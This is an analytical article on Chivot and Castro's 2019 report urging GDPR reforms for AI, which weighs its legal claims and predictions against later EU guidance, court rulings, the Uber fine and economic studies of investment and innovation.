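# Eline Chivot and Daniel Castro's 2019 Report on Reforming the GDPR for AI

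## What the 2019 report argued and proposed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It has applied since 25 May 2018. On 13 May 2019, Chivot and Castro published *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR to Remain Competitive in the Algorithmic Economy*, which argued that the law would slow the development and use of artificial intelligence in Europe and asked EU policymakers to amend it in five ways.

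The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with staff in Washington and Brussels, published the report. Eline Chivot was a senior policy analyst there. She had previously managed relations with the digital technology industry at one of the largest trade associations in Brussels, according to the Center's *Eline Chivot* page. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Eline Chivot* page, she later advised the European People's Party, the main center-right party in EU politics, and then joined the European Commission as a policy analyst. Daniel Castro directed the Center and was vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank on science and technology policy. He became ITIF's president on 4 May 2026 (ITIF 2026). He had also co-written the Center's earlier report on the subject, *The Impact of the EU’s New Data Protection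 Regulation on AI* (Wallace and Castro 2018), which made much of the same case two months before the GDPR began to apply.

The Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center* page describes the Center as part of the nonprofit, nonpartisan ITIF and lists its supporters as corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Walmart, drug makers and broadband companies. Several of these companies have a direct commercial interest in how the EU regulates data. However, the list is recent and gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell from it who paid for work in 2019.

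### The GDPR rules at issue

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller needs a legal basis for any processing, and Article 6 lists six. The person may have consented. The processing may be necessary to carry out a contract with that person, comply with a legal obligation, protect someone's vital interests, or perform a task in the public interest or under official authority. The controller may also have a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh. Consent is therefore only one of the six legal bases, although Chivot and Castro write of a "requirement for organizations to obtain user consent to process data".

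Article 5 adds data minimization, which limits a controller to the data its purpose requires, and purpose limitation, which bars it from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one stated at collection. If the new use rests on neither consent nor a specific law, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption. With suitable safeguards, scientific research and statistics count as compatible. Chivot and Castro describe purpose limitation as a general prohibition on new uses. Wallace and Castro had set out the compatibility test, but doubted that it would let a company add a completely new function to an AI system without asking its customers again.

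Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, made without meaningful human involvement, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A token reviewer is not enough, since the official guidelines that Chivot and Castro quote call for someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision".

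Under Articles 13 to 15, controllers that take such decisions must also tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. They must do this around the time they obtain the data and again whenever a person asks. In 2019 it was unclear how much detail this required. Recital 71, part of the law's non-binding preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the individual decision, but the articles do not. The Court of Justice, which gives binding interpretations of EU law, had not yet ruled on the point.

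Breaches of any of these rules fall into the higher band of fines in Article 83, which allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities must ensure each fine is "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". They must also weigh eleven factors, including the damage people suffered and whether the controller acted intentionally or negligently.

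### The case against the GDPR

Chivot and Castro begin by arguing that an Internet economy emerged in the mid-1990s, a data economy followed in the mid-2000s, and the coming "algorithmic economy" would reward organizations for their ability to use data through AI. They believe legislators wrote the GDPR with the first two stages in mind. They date its first draft to 2014, before machine learning (software that derives its own rules from examples) was widely known. The Commission actually proposed the regulation in 2012, which if anything helps their point.

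Chivot and Castro argue that the GDPR creates an "artificial scarcity of data". Many machine-learning systems become more accurate with more examples, but a company often cannot tell beforehand which data will be useful, because much of the value appears only when it combines data sets. Purpose limitation requires the company to name a purpose before it collects any data, and data minimization stops it from collecting more than that purpose needs. The company therefore cannot collect data just because they might prove valuable, or freely try old data on a new problem.

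Chivot and Castro offer fairly thin evidence for this. They cite a 2017 survey in which data scientists named access to data as the top barrier to successful AI projects, but the survey predates the GDPR's application. They mention BenevolentAI, a British company that mined clinical trials and academic papers for new drugs, but don't name any data that the GDPR had prevented it from using. They also point to China, where companies had access to data on hundreds of millions of Internet and phone users. Wallace and Castro had a more concrete case, although it arose under the older law. The Royal Free Hospital in London had used the records of 1.6 million patients to test a tool for diagnosing kidney injuries, and the British regulator objected because the hospital had collected those records to treat the patients.

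Chivot and Castro argue that requiring human review of automated decisions removes much of the reason to automate them. An organization has to maintain a second, manual process for everyone who requests a review, and be able to run it at scale. Reviews cost more when the system is more sophisticated, because reviewers need more time and expertise to understand what it did. A company that has an employee make the same decision from the start doesn't face this requirement. They conclude that the GDPR therefore encourages companies to use people even where people are slower or less effective.

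The duty to explain is hard to meet with a neural network, which learns by adjusting a great many numerical weights that do not translate into reasons a person can read. Chivot and Castro quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls such systems "completely opaque" even to experts. Yet the guidelines call for enough information for people to understand the reasons for a decision, and the GDPR requires it to be in concise, plain language. A company that cannot provide this will have to choose a simpler model, which may be less accurate or less safe. This argument assumes that accuracy and interpretability trade off against each other, a premise that Wallace and Castro had stated outright.

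The rest of the case concerns compliance costs and legal uncertainty. Companies have to pay for consent procedures and data protection officers, and Chivot and Castro put the initial cost for the world's 500 largest companies at $7.8 billion. Some of that money might otherwise have gone into AI. Ambiguous provisions, unpredictable regulators and steep fines would also make companies cautious enough to give up uses of data that the law was never meant to stop. Courts might eventually clear up the ambiguities, but American and Chinese businesses outside the GDPR's reach would not wait for them to do so.

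Foreign companies that serve Europeans must obey the GDPR too. But Wallace and Castro had argued that its restrictions burden European companies more, because data about Europeans usually matter more to them than to rivals whose main markets lie elsewhere.

### Why national efforts would not be enough

Several governments were already trying to widen access to data. Chivot and Castro found many of these efforts useful, but most national AI strategies dealt with public-sector or non-personal data. Germany proposed to make public data "open by default", and Denmark planned to release five public data sets. France intended to go further and let companies in certain industries use personal data without consent, under the GDPR's public-interest provisions. The United Kingdom, still a member state at the time, had proposed data trusts, which are reusable agreements that would let organizations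 share data without working out new legal terms each time. Governments were also publishing open data, though the amount and quality varied a good deal between countries.

Chivot and Castro argued that none of this could make up for the GDPR. The initiatives covered only some countries and sectors, and no national government could lift all of the restrictions in an EU regulation. Different public-interest exemptions in each country would also work against the single digital market that the GDPR was supposed to create.

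### The five amendments

Chivot described the aim as "mending, not ending, the GDPR" in *New Report Shows GDPR Limits AI in Europe* (2019), ITIF's press release for the report. She and Castro expected resistance from policymakers who saw the law as an ethical commitment. They argued that data-driven research into a rare childhood illness is also an ethical choice, and that targeted changes need not weaken human dignity or other fundamental rights.

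EU or national law currently has to provide for the processing of personal data in the public interest. Chivot and Castro propose letting an independent advisory body authorize it for the whole EU, in areas such as health care, education and the environment. They do not say who would appoint the body or what tests it would apply. They want it to be responsible for promoting data innovation, which is an unusual mandate for a body that decides on exceptions to data protection.

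Organizations could also use data they already hold for new purposes if the new use poses only minimal risk of harm to individuals and the data stay with the same controller. Chivot and Castro do not define minimal risk. None of the five amendments addresses the collection of new data, so data minimization, which was half of their complaint about scarcity, would not change.

Chivot and Castro would delete the broad right to human review of automated decisions. Any remaining duties of transparency, oversight or explanation would become technology-neutral, so they would depend on the nature and seriousness of the decision and apply whether a person or an algorithm made it. Their example is a right to appeal credit decisions. They reason that human decisions can be more biased and harder to inspect than algorithmic ones, so a safeguard that applies only to algorithms does little for consumers.

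Chivot and Castro proposed that, where the law still required disclosure, controllers would only have to provide basic information about how a system works and which data it involves. Controllers would no longer have to give a detailed account of the system's logic, because such an account may not exist, may be impractical to provide or may reveal proprietary information.

Finally, the report proposed making fines proportional to the harm to individuals and to the company's culpability. Article 83 already requires authorities to consider both, but under the amendment these factors would determine the size of the fine. Chivot and Castro were especially concerned about fines for insufficient disclosures about algorithms, for which they considered the existing maximum far too high.

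Chivot and Castro intended these reforms as an interim step. They wanted the EU to eventually simplify the GDPR drastically and rebuild it around preventing harm to consumers.

The 2018 list was longer. Wallace and Castro had made ten recommendations, and three of them disappeared.

| Subject | March 2018 | May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of algorithmic decisions | Remove the right | Remove the right |
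| Duties to review or explain | Make them technology-neutral | Make them technology-neutral |
| Meaningful information | Accept a basic description | Accept a basic description |
| Fines | Tie to harm and culpability | Tie to harm and culpability |
| Reuse of data | Allow without new consent, within limits on risk and transfer | Allow at minimal risk, without transfer |
| Public interest | National governments use existing powers broadly | An advisory body authorizes processing EU-wide |
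| Complexity of the law | Simplify now | Simplify eventually |
| Right to erasure | Curtail it where deletion would damage an AI system | No proposal |
| Data portability | Let customers share the cost of very large requests | No proposal |
| De-identified data | Issue clearer guidelines | No proposal |

Wallace and Castro's 2018 report gave two different thresholds for restricting the reuse of data. Its summary would rule out uses with a "significant risk", while the fuller recommendation would rule out uses with any risk. The 2019 wording falls somewhere between the two. The tone softened too. The 2018 report called the GDPR "the wrong framework for AI", while the 2019 report also called it a "needed EU-wide privacy framework".

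### An online lender, before and after

Both reports use loans as an example. An online lender might train a neural network on its records of past loans, then use the network's scores to accept or refuse applicants without involving an employee.

The lender collected the old records it would use as training data to run those customers' loans. Under the GDPR, unless it has their consent for the new use, it must consider the factors in Article 6(4) and be able to show that training a scoring model is compatible with the original purpose. It must also inform those customers before it begins. Each item of data must be necessary for the scoring, which is easy to argue for repayment history and harder for the make of an applicant's phone. For new applicants, the lender can probably rely on the contract basis, since they have asked for a loan and it has to assess them before offering one.

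Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, so the lender needs one of the three exceptions to let the network decide. It might argue that automated scoring is necessary for the contract, or ask for explicit consent. In both cases a refused applicant can ask for a human to intervene, make their case and contest the result. The employee who handles the request needs the power to overrule the network and enough understanding to know when to do so. The lender must also give applicants meaningful information about the logic of the score. If a lender with a turnover of €100 million fails in any of this, it can be fined up to €20 million, a fifth of its annual revenue, because the limit is €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. Wallace and Castro had complained of this effect on smaller companies.

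With the five amendments in force, the lender could train on its own loan records without the compatibility test if the risk was minimal, though it is unclear whose risk would count. Training hardly affects the customers in those records, but the finished score may lead the lender to refuse loans to new applicants. The lender would still need a legal basis and a reason for each item of data it collected, and the amendment would not help it obtain repayment records from another company. The public-interest body would probably have no role in ordinary commercial lending.

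Automatic refusals would no longer need one of the three exceptions, and applicants would lose the general right to human review. If lawmakers adopted the suggested right to appeal credit decisions, the lender would still have to run an appeals procedure, as would a competitor with human loan officers. Chivot and Castro do not say whether a person must hear the appeal, and most of the lender's saving depends on that. Wallace and Castro had outlined a scale of duties for lenders. They thought a refused applicant should be able to learn exactly what information the decision was based on, while a borrower facing a demand for early repayment might deserve a more specific explanation.

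The lender could shorten its explanation to a brief notice saying that a model trained on past loans estimates the chance of repayment from income, debts and payment history. The applicant would not find out which of these counted against them. If the notice was inadequate but harmed nobody, the fine would be small. Under the 2018 proposal there would be no fine, since Wallace and Castro wanted none for activities that do no harm.

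### The predictions

Some of the damage, in the authors' view, had already happened, including the loss of up to 39,000 jobs through lower venture capital investment. Most of their claims concern the future. Put as statements that evidence could bear out or contradict, Chivot and Castro predicted that, unless the EU amended the GDPR:

- companies in the EU would find it harder to develop and deploy AI, and would lose out to competitors in North America and Asia;
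- many businesses would avoid certain types of AI, especially the more sophisticated ones, even where these were more accurate, safe and efficient;
- companies would limit their use of data further than the law intended;
- the EU would fail to become a leader in the algorithmic economy.

They also thought that reforms of this kind would "likely receive broad support within the EU".

Chivot and Castro attached no dates or sizes to any of these forecasts. They also did not specify on which measure European companies would fall behind, or how to tell the GDPR's share of a European lag from that of other causes.

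## How the report was received and how the disputed rules were later applied

Chivot and Castro published their report twelve days before the GDPR's first anniversary, and the clearest signs of public attention date from around then. According to ITIF, Reuters cited the report in an anniversary article as making a case for modifying the law. The quotation ITIF recorded covers three of the five proposals, omitting those on explanations and fines. On 23 May, ITIF (2019) announced that Chivot and Castro had also restated their argument in an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, many of whose members apply the law inside companies. There they argued that moving first mattered as much in AI as it had with the Internet in the 1990s.

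The report appears to have drawn few direct replies. Futurium, the European Commission's site for policy discussion, reproduces the abstract on a page titled *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR To Remain Competitive*, which shows no comments. The main objections to the report's legal claims come from other work on the same rules, some of which predates the report.

EU institutions considered the same questions in 2020 and reached a different conclusion. In June the European Commission published its first review of the GDPR, *Data Protection as a Pillar of Citizens' Empowerment*. The Commission found that the law had met its objectives, thought it was too early to draw definite conclusions, and proposed no general revision. It thought the GDPR's technology-neutral principles could cover AI, although regulators still had to clarify how. It also acknowledged that small companies found compliance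 difficult.

In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a study for the European Parliament, Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia agreed that purpose limitation, data minimization and the limits on automated decisions were in tension with the way AI uses data. But they thought authorities could interpret these rules flexibly, for example by accepting larger data sets if controllers made it harder to identify the people in them. If the rules were read this way, they thought the GDPR would not substantially hinder AI or put European companies at a disadvantage, and would need no major changes.

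Sartor and Lagioia also warned that the law left many questions about AI unanswered, and that the resulting uncertainty and cost could needlessly hold back AI's development. Chivot and Castro held a similar view but wanted the law amended, while Sartor and Lagioia wanted guidance from regulators. Sartor and Lagioia's view on competitiveness was a legal judgment about what the GDPR permits, and they did not measure what companies were doing.

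### Consent and the reuse of data

Chivot and Castro call public-interest processing "a loophole to the consent requirements" and write that organizations cannot repurpose data "without re-obtaining consent". Both statements are incorrect. Consent is one of six legal bases for processing data, and Article 6(4) allows reuse for compatible purposes without it.

A better version of Chivot and Castro's complaint is that in 2019 a company could not know whether the alternatives to consent would cover machine learning. It would have to argue that people's rights did not outweigh its interest, or that training a model was compatible with the purpose for which it had collected the data, and a regulator might disagree years later. Article 9 also generally prohibits processing health data and other sensitive data, and explicit consent is often the most practical exception for a private company.

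The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national data protection authorities that issues common guidance on the GDPR, published Opinion 28/2024 on AI models in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The board accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train and deploy a model if they have a lawful and clearly defined interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. Its examples of possible legitimate interests were a chatbot that assists users and the detection of cyber threats. Whether people's rights outweigh the interest depends largely on what they could reasonably expect, including whether they knew that their data were online.

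The EDPB's opinion also created new risks for developers. If the likelihood of extracting personal data from a model is more than insignificant, the model is not anonymous and the GDPR still applies to it. Authorities can order developers to delete models they trained unlawfully. The EDPB did not analyze the compatibility test in Article 6(4), the rule Chivot and Castro most wanted to relax.

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne allowed the reuse of data on a very large scale when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis, and Meta had given users a way to object. The ruling came in summary proceedings, so other courts may still take a different view.

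The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted on 7 July 2026 as a draft for consultation, apply the same three conditions to private companies that collect training data from the Internet. Developers do not have to notify each person if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. They should set precise criteria for what they collect, filter out certain categories of data, avoid websites that clearly oppose scraping and consider using synthetic data instead. The EDPB also allows for the incidental collection of sensitive data in some cases, based on a Court of Justice ruling about search engines, as long as the developer takes measures to prevent such data from being collected and spread.

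The draft does not cover an organization's own data, so it would not help the online lender that wants to train on its past loans. Chivot and Castro were wrong about the need for consent but right to expect a long period of uncertainty. The EDPB issued its opinion on AI models more than six years after the GDPR began to apply.

### Human review

Chivot and Castro write that when an AI system decides a person's loan application, that person "has the right to have a human review that decision". They do not mention the three exceptions in Article 22, but this omission barely weakens their argument about cost. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still offer human intervention on request. Only the exception for decisions authorized by law can remove that duty, and that law must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

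In another respect, Chivot and Castro made the rule sound milder than it is. They described a company that automates its decisions and keeps a manual process for "individuals who opt out". The official guidelines already treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody objects. The Court of Justice confirmed this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency (C-634/21).

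A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, arguing that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would leave applicants without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, having made no decision, would not have to tell them. The Court left the German court to determine whether national law authorized the scoring, but had serious doubts that this law was compatible with the GDPR.

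A company that only sells scores may therefore need one of the exceptions in Article 22, even when another company refuses the loan. Later decisions have also gone against automated credit checks. PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital marketing, reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting sites.

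Chivot and Castro were right that Article 22 would constrain automated lending, and they probably underestimated its reach. Companies can still use an algorithm to advise a person who makes the decision. VinciWorks, a compliance company, distinguishes an algorithm that flags a case for someone to investigate from one that decides the outcome. But the person must meaningfully review the case. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on draft guidance under which reviewers must have the power to overrule the algorithm and must use that power when warranted.

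The number of reviews that companies have to carry out is harder to establish. According to PPC Land, a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026 found that almost 40 percent of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in. This lack of awareness may keep the cost of reviews below what Chivot and Castro feared, but it does not count in the law's favor.

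### What companies must explain

Chivot and Castro state in the main text of their report that companies "must be able to explain how an AI system makes decisions". They are more careful in an endnote, where they acknowledge a debate over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation and say the disagreement makes future requirements hard to predict.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the GDPR contains no such right. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. Only Recital 71, which is not binding, mentions explaining a particular decision. Legislators had considered stronger wording for the articles but dropped it. Under Articles 13 and 14, controllers must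 provide information before a decision is made, so it can only describe the system in general. Wachter and colleagues read the similar wording of Article 15 in the same way. They did not welcome this result and recommended that legislators strengthen the law.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is only meaningful if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. For example, someone refused a loan would struggle to contest the decision without knowing the reason for it.

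In February 2025, the Court of Justice took a position closer to that of Selbst and Powles (C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The Court held that Article 15 entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach that result. The agency could not meet this obligation by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. Telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough.

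The Court requires an answer about the individual, which is more than the "basic explanation" that Chivot and Castro proposed. Under their amendment, a lender could have sent the same notice to every applicant.

However, the ruling also weakens their claim that companies cannot explain neural networks. Suppose a lender's network rejects an applicant who earns €2,000 a month and has missed two payments. Without interpreting the network's weights, the lender can run it again with different figures, and might find that it would have accepted her with an income of €2,400 or with only one missed payment. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had suggested explanations of this kind in 2017. They have limits, since a model with hundreds of inputs may allow many such explanations and the lender chooses which to give.

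Chivot and Castro also wanted to protect proprietary information. The Court held that a controller claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right of access. It also held that national law cannot exclude access in every case involving a trade secret.

According to PPC Land, the Dutch regulator opened a consultation in April 2026 on a 31-page draft about explanations, including the line between general and specific explanations and the limits trade secrets place on disclosure.

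### Fines and the Uber case

Article 83 of the GDPR already required fines to be proportionate and to take account of harm and culpability, the two factors that Chivot and Castro wanted to be decisive. They had also complained of steep fines for violations "whether intentional or not". In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21) that authorities can fine a controller only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The ruling gives companies limited protection, because a controller can be negligent without knowing that it is breaking the law.

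A company's size still strongly influences the amount of a fine. Under guidelines that the EDPB finalized in 2023, authorities choose a starting amount based on the seriousness of the infringement and the company's turnover. For the most serious infringements, the starting amount is between 20 and 100 percent of the legal maximum. Authorities then adjust it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.

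In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine so far for automated decisions. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that it is also the second-largest GDPR fine for any infringement, after one against Meta.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation or, if they persisted, permanent deactivation. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber had breached the prohibition in Article 22 and had not told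 drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organization, took a complaint from 171 French drivers to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) summarizes the reasoning: no human took part in the deactivations, and drivers who lost access to their accounts could not earn money through the platform. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for informing drivers poorly and €290 million in 2024 for sending data to the United States.

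The Dutch authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 and the European fining guidelines, as Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026) explains. The authority did not publish the full decision with its announcement, so the steps of the calculation are not public. PPC Land puts the turnover at about €44.5 billion. The legal maximum of 4 percent would then be €1.78 billion, and the fine would be about 1.85 percent of turnover, or 46 percent of the maximum. The authority has not divided the fine between the automated decisions and the lack of information.

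Uber calls the fine disproportionate. In a statement in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it objected that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) differs slightly, reporting that Uber said it no longer deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final judgment by October 2026.

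The case supports Chivot and Castro's concern about the size of fines. The authority used Uber's turnover from three years after the violations ended, when the company had grown considerably (its 2022 revenue was about $32 billion). Uber's growth therefore increased the fine even though the harm had not increased. The cost per person cannot be calculated from the figure of 126 drivers, which covers one year and leaves out fraud suspensions. The authority has not published a total.

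But Chivot and Castro also regarded this kind of harm as important. They wanted safeguards to depend on how serious a decision is, and losing one's income is serious whether a manager or a computer causes it. Their amendments might have allowed a right to appeal against deactivation, but not a general rule that a human must be involved. Uber also did not have to choose between an accurate but opaque system and a simpler one, because the authority objected to the absence of a person. Uber now says it uses human review, so this is evidently possible for a company of its scale.

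It is also unclear how much one fine of this size should worry other companies. According to EDPB statistics cited by PPC Land, the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03 percent of its cases between 2018 and 2023. Companies have challenged many of the largest penalties, and by May 2026 close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had either failed in court or remained under challenge. A Rome court annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI, and a court in Luxembourg sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator. A company estimating its risk therefore faces a small chance of an enormous fine that may not survive an appeal, which is close to the unpredictability that Chivot and Castro described.

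The EU has moved further away from the report's position on human review for platform workers. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Uber's drivers may also seek compensation. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action. A court hearing such a case would have to consider what the drivers lost, which is closer to the measure Chivot and Castro wanted for fines.

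## Whether the GDPR held back European AI

Chivot and Castro give two figures for the GDPR's economic harm, up to 39,000 lost jobs and $7.8 billion in initial compliance costs for the world's 500 largest companies. Neither is specific to AI. The job figure is the top of a very wide range, and the compliance figure is a forecast.

### The 39,000 jobs

Chivot and Castro cite a Forbes article for the job figure. The underlying research is *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), in which the economists Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. They used difference-in-differences, the standard method in this field. They took the change in the EU after the GDPR began to apply, subtracted the change in the United States over the same period, and attributed the remainder to the GDPR. This works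 only if deals in both places would have followed the same trend without the law. They estimated that the GDPR reduced the weekly number of EU deals by 17.6 percent and the amount raised per deal by 39.6 percent.

To estimate the effect on jobs, Jia and colleagues looked at EU startups up to three years old, which closed 690 deals averaging $3.32 million in the third quarter of 2018. They had estimated that the GDPR cut the number of such deals by 19 percent and their size by 27 percent. Without those cuts, the startups would have closed about 852 deals averaging $4.55 million and raised $1.59 billion more that quarter, or roughly $4.8 billion more over a year. The researchers then divided the annual shortfall by the amount a young startup raises per employee per year.

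Most of the uncertainty comes from that last step, because the database gave staff numbers only in brackets, such as 1 to 10. The estimated loss ranges from 4,705 jobs if every startup is at the bottom of its bracket, where funding per employee is $1.02 million a year, to 38,931 if every startup is at the top, where it is $123,000. Chivot and Castro used the higher estimate. Another method gave 3,604 to 29,819 jobs, the range Jia and colleagues put in their introduction. They called the calculation "back-of-the-envelope" and warned that it would overstate the loss if investors had only moved money from Europe to the United States, because the same dollars would then count as both a European fall and an American rise.

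Later work also found a fall in investment. The version published in 2021, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, used data from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), EU ventures had 26.1 percent fewer monthly deals relative to American ones, and about 31 percent fewer if their business relied heavily on data. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. Neither that summary nor the economists' own, *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), repeats the job estimate.

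NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) finds the effect mainly among American investors, who led 21 percent fewer EU deals after May 2018, relative to deals in the United States, and invested about $1.6 billion a year less in the EU. The decline among EU investors was not statistically significant, and the decline among American investors eased over time. Dividing $1.6 billion by the 2018 figures for funding per employee would give between about 1,600 and 13,000 jobs, although the two studies cover different ventures.

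The latest version of that research, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), also compares industries that depend more on data with those that depend less. In the more data-dependent European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no EU participants fell by 19.2 percent in relative terms. The evidence that the GDPR deterred American investors is therefore fairly good, but none of these estimates isolates AI startups.

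### The $7.8 billion

For the compliance cost, Chivot and Castro cite *Why the GDPR Will Make Your Online Experience Worse*, an opinion article that Castro co-wrote with McLaughlin in 2018. CPO Magazine's *Global 500 Faces GDPR Compliance Costs of $7.8 Billion* traces the number to a survey that the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the accounting firm EY conducted before the GDPR applied. The largest companies planned to spend an average of $15.775 million each over the following year, mostly on new staff, which comes to about $7.9 billion for 500 companies.

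The smallest of these companies had annual revenue of $21.6 billion, so the average budget was less than 0.1 percent of its revenue. The group also includes American and Asian companies, so the total cannot be evidence of a European disadvantage. The survey's average for companies with fewer than 5,000 employees, $550,000, fits Chivot and Castro's argument better, because that amount would be a heavier burden on a small company.

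EY (2021) later misstated the forecast, writing that the GDPR was projected to cost "Fortune 500 companies almost $8 billion each year". This presented planned spending for one year as an annual cost and applied the figure to a list of American companies.

### Effects on data use and innovation

In *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed the economic research on the law and innovation. They had expected modest effects at most, but concluded that the GDPR was significantly harming innovation in Europe. They reached this view despite rejecting two of the best-known studies.

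One of these is by Janssen and colleagues, who found that around 2018 a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and the entry of new apps fell by half. However, Google was changing its review process and removing low-quality apps at the time, and there was no comparable exit from Apple's store. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of app revenue in Google's store, so a European law is unlikely to be the reason so many developers left.

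Demirer and colleagues compared European and American customers of a global cloud-computing provider. By 2020 the European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing power than expected from earlier trends. Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by 20 percent. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that the largest drop was among manufacturers, which have less reason to handle personal data than software companies. European demand for cloud services also quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, but American demand grew faster, and an AI boom that began in the United States around 2018 could explain much of the difference.

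The GDPR's financial effect seems to fall mostly on smaller firms. In 2022, Frey, Presidente and a co-author estimated that exposure to the GDPR had reduced profits by 8 percent on average. According to the abstract quoted by Technology Liberation Front (2022), the effect on small technology companies was almost double that.

Blind, Niebel and Rammer studied German firms with data up to 2020 and found no fall in total innovation. Sales of products new to the firm but not to the market rose by 1.8 percent, while sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9 percent. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that some of the additional innovations were existing products that firms had altered to comply with the law. These effects are small but could matter if they accumulate.

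Surveys suggest that the GDPR may have held back European AI. In 2019, 14 percent of German companies told Bitkom, the digital industry's association, that the GDPR had caused them to abandon or not attempt an innovation project in the past year. In every survey since, the share has been at least 56 percent. Bitkom's members have an interest in lighter rules, and companies may blame the law for projects that would have failed anyway. But ZEW, an economic research institute, also found a rise when it asked specifically about AI. In 2024, 24 percent of German firms in the information economy said the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13 percent in 2020.

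Medical research comes closest to the "artificial scarcity of data" that Chivot and Castro described. One Scandinavian consortium reported spending more time on GDPR compliance than on research during a three-year project, and a German university hospital shared very little data despite political pressure and willing researchers. There is little reliable quantitative evidence, though, and the GDPR may not always be the cause. A Finnish study found that a national law on the reuse of health data, not the GDPR, had harmed research using medical registries.

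### Effects on AI itself

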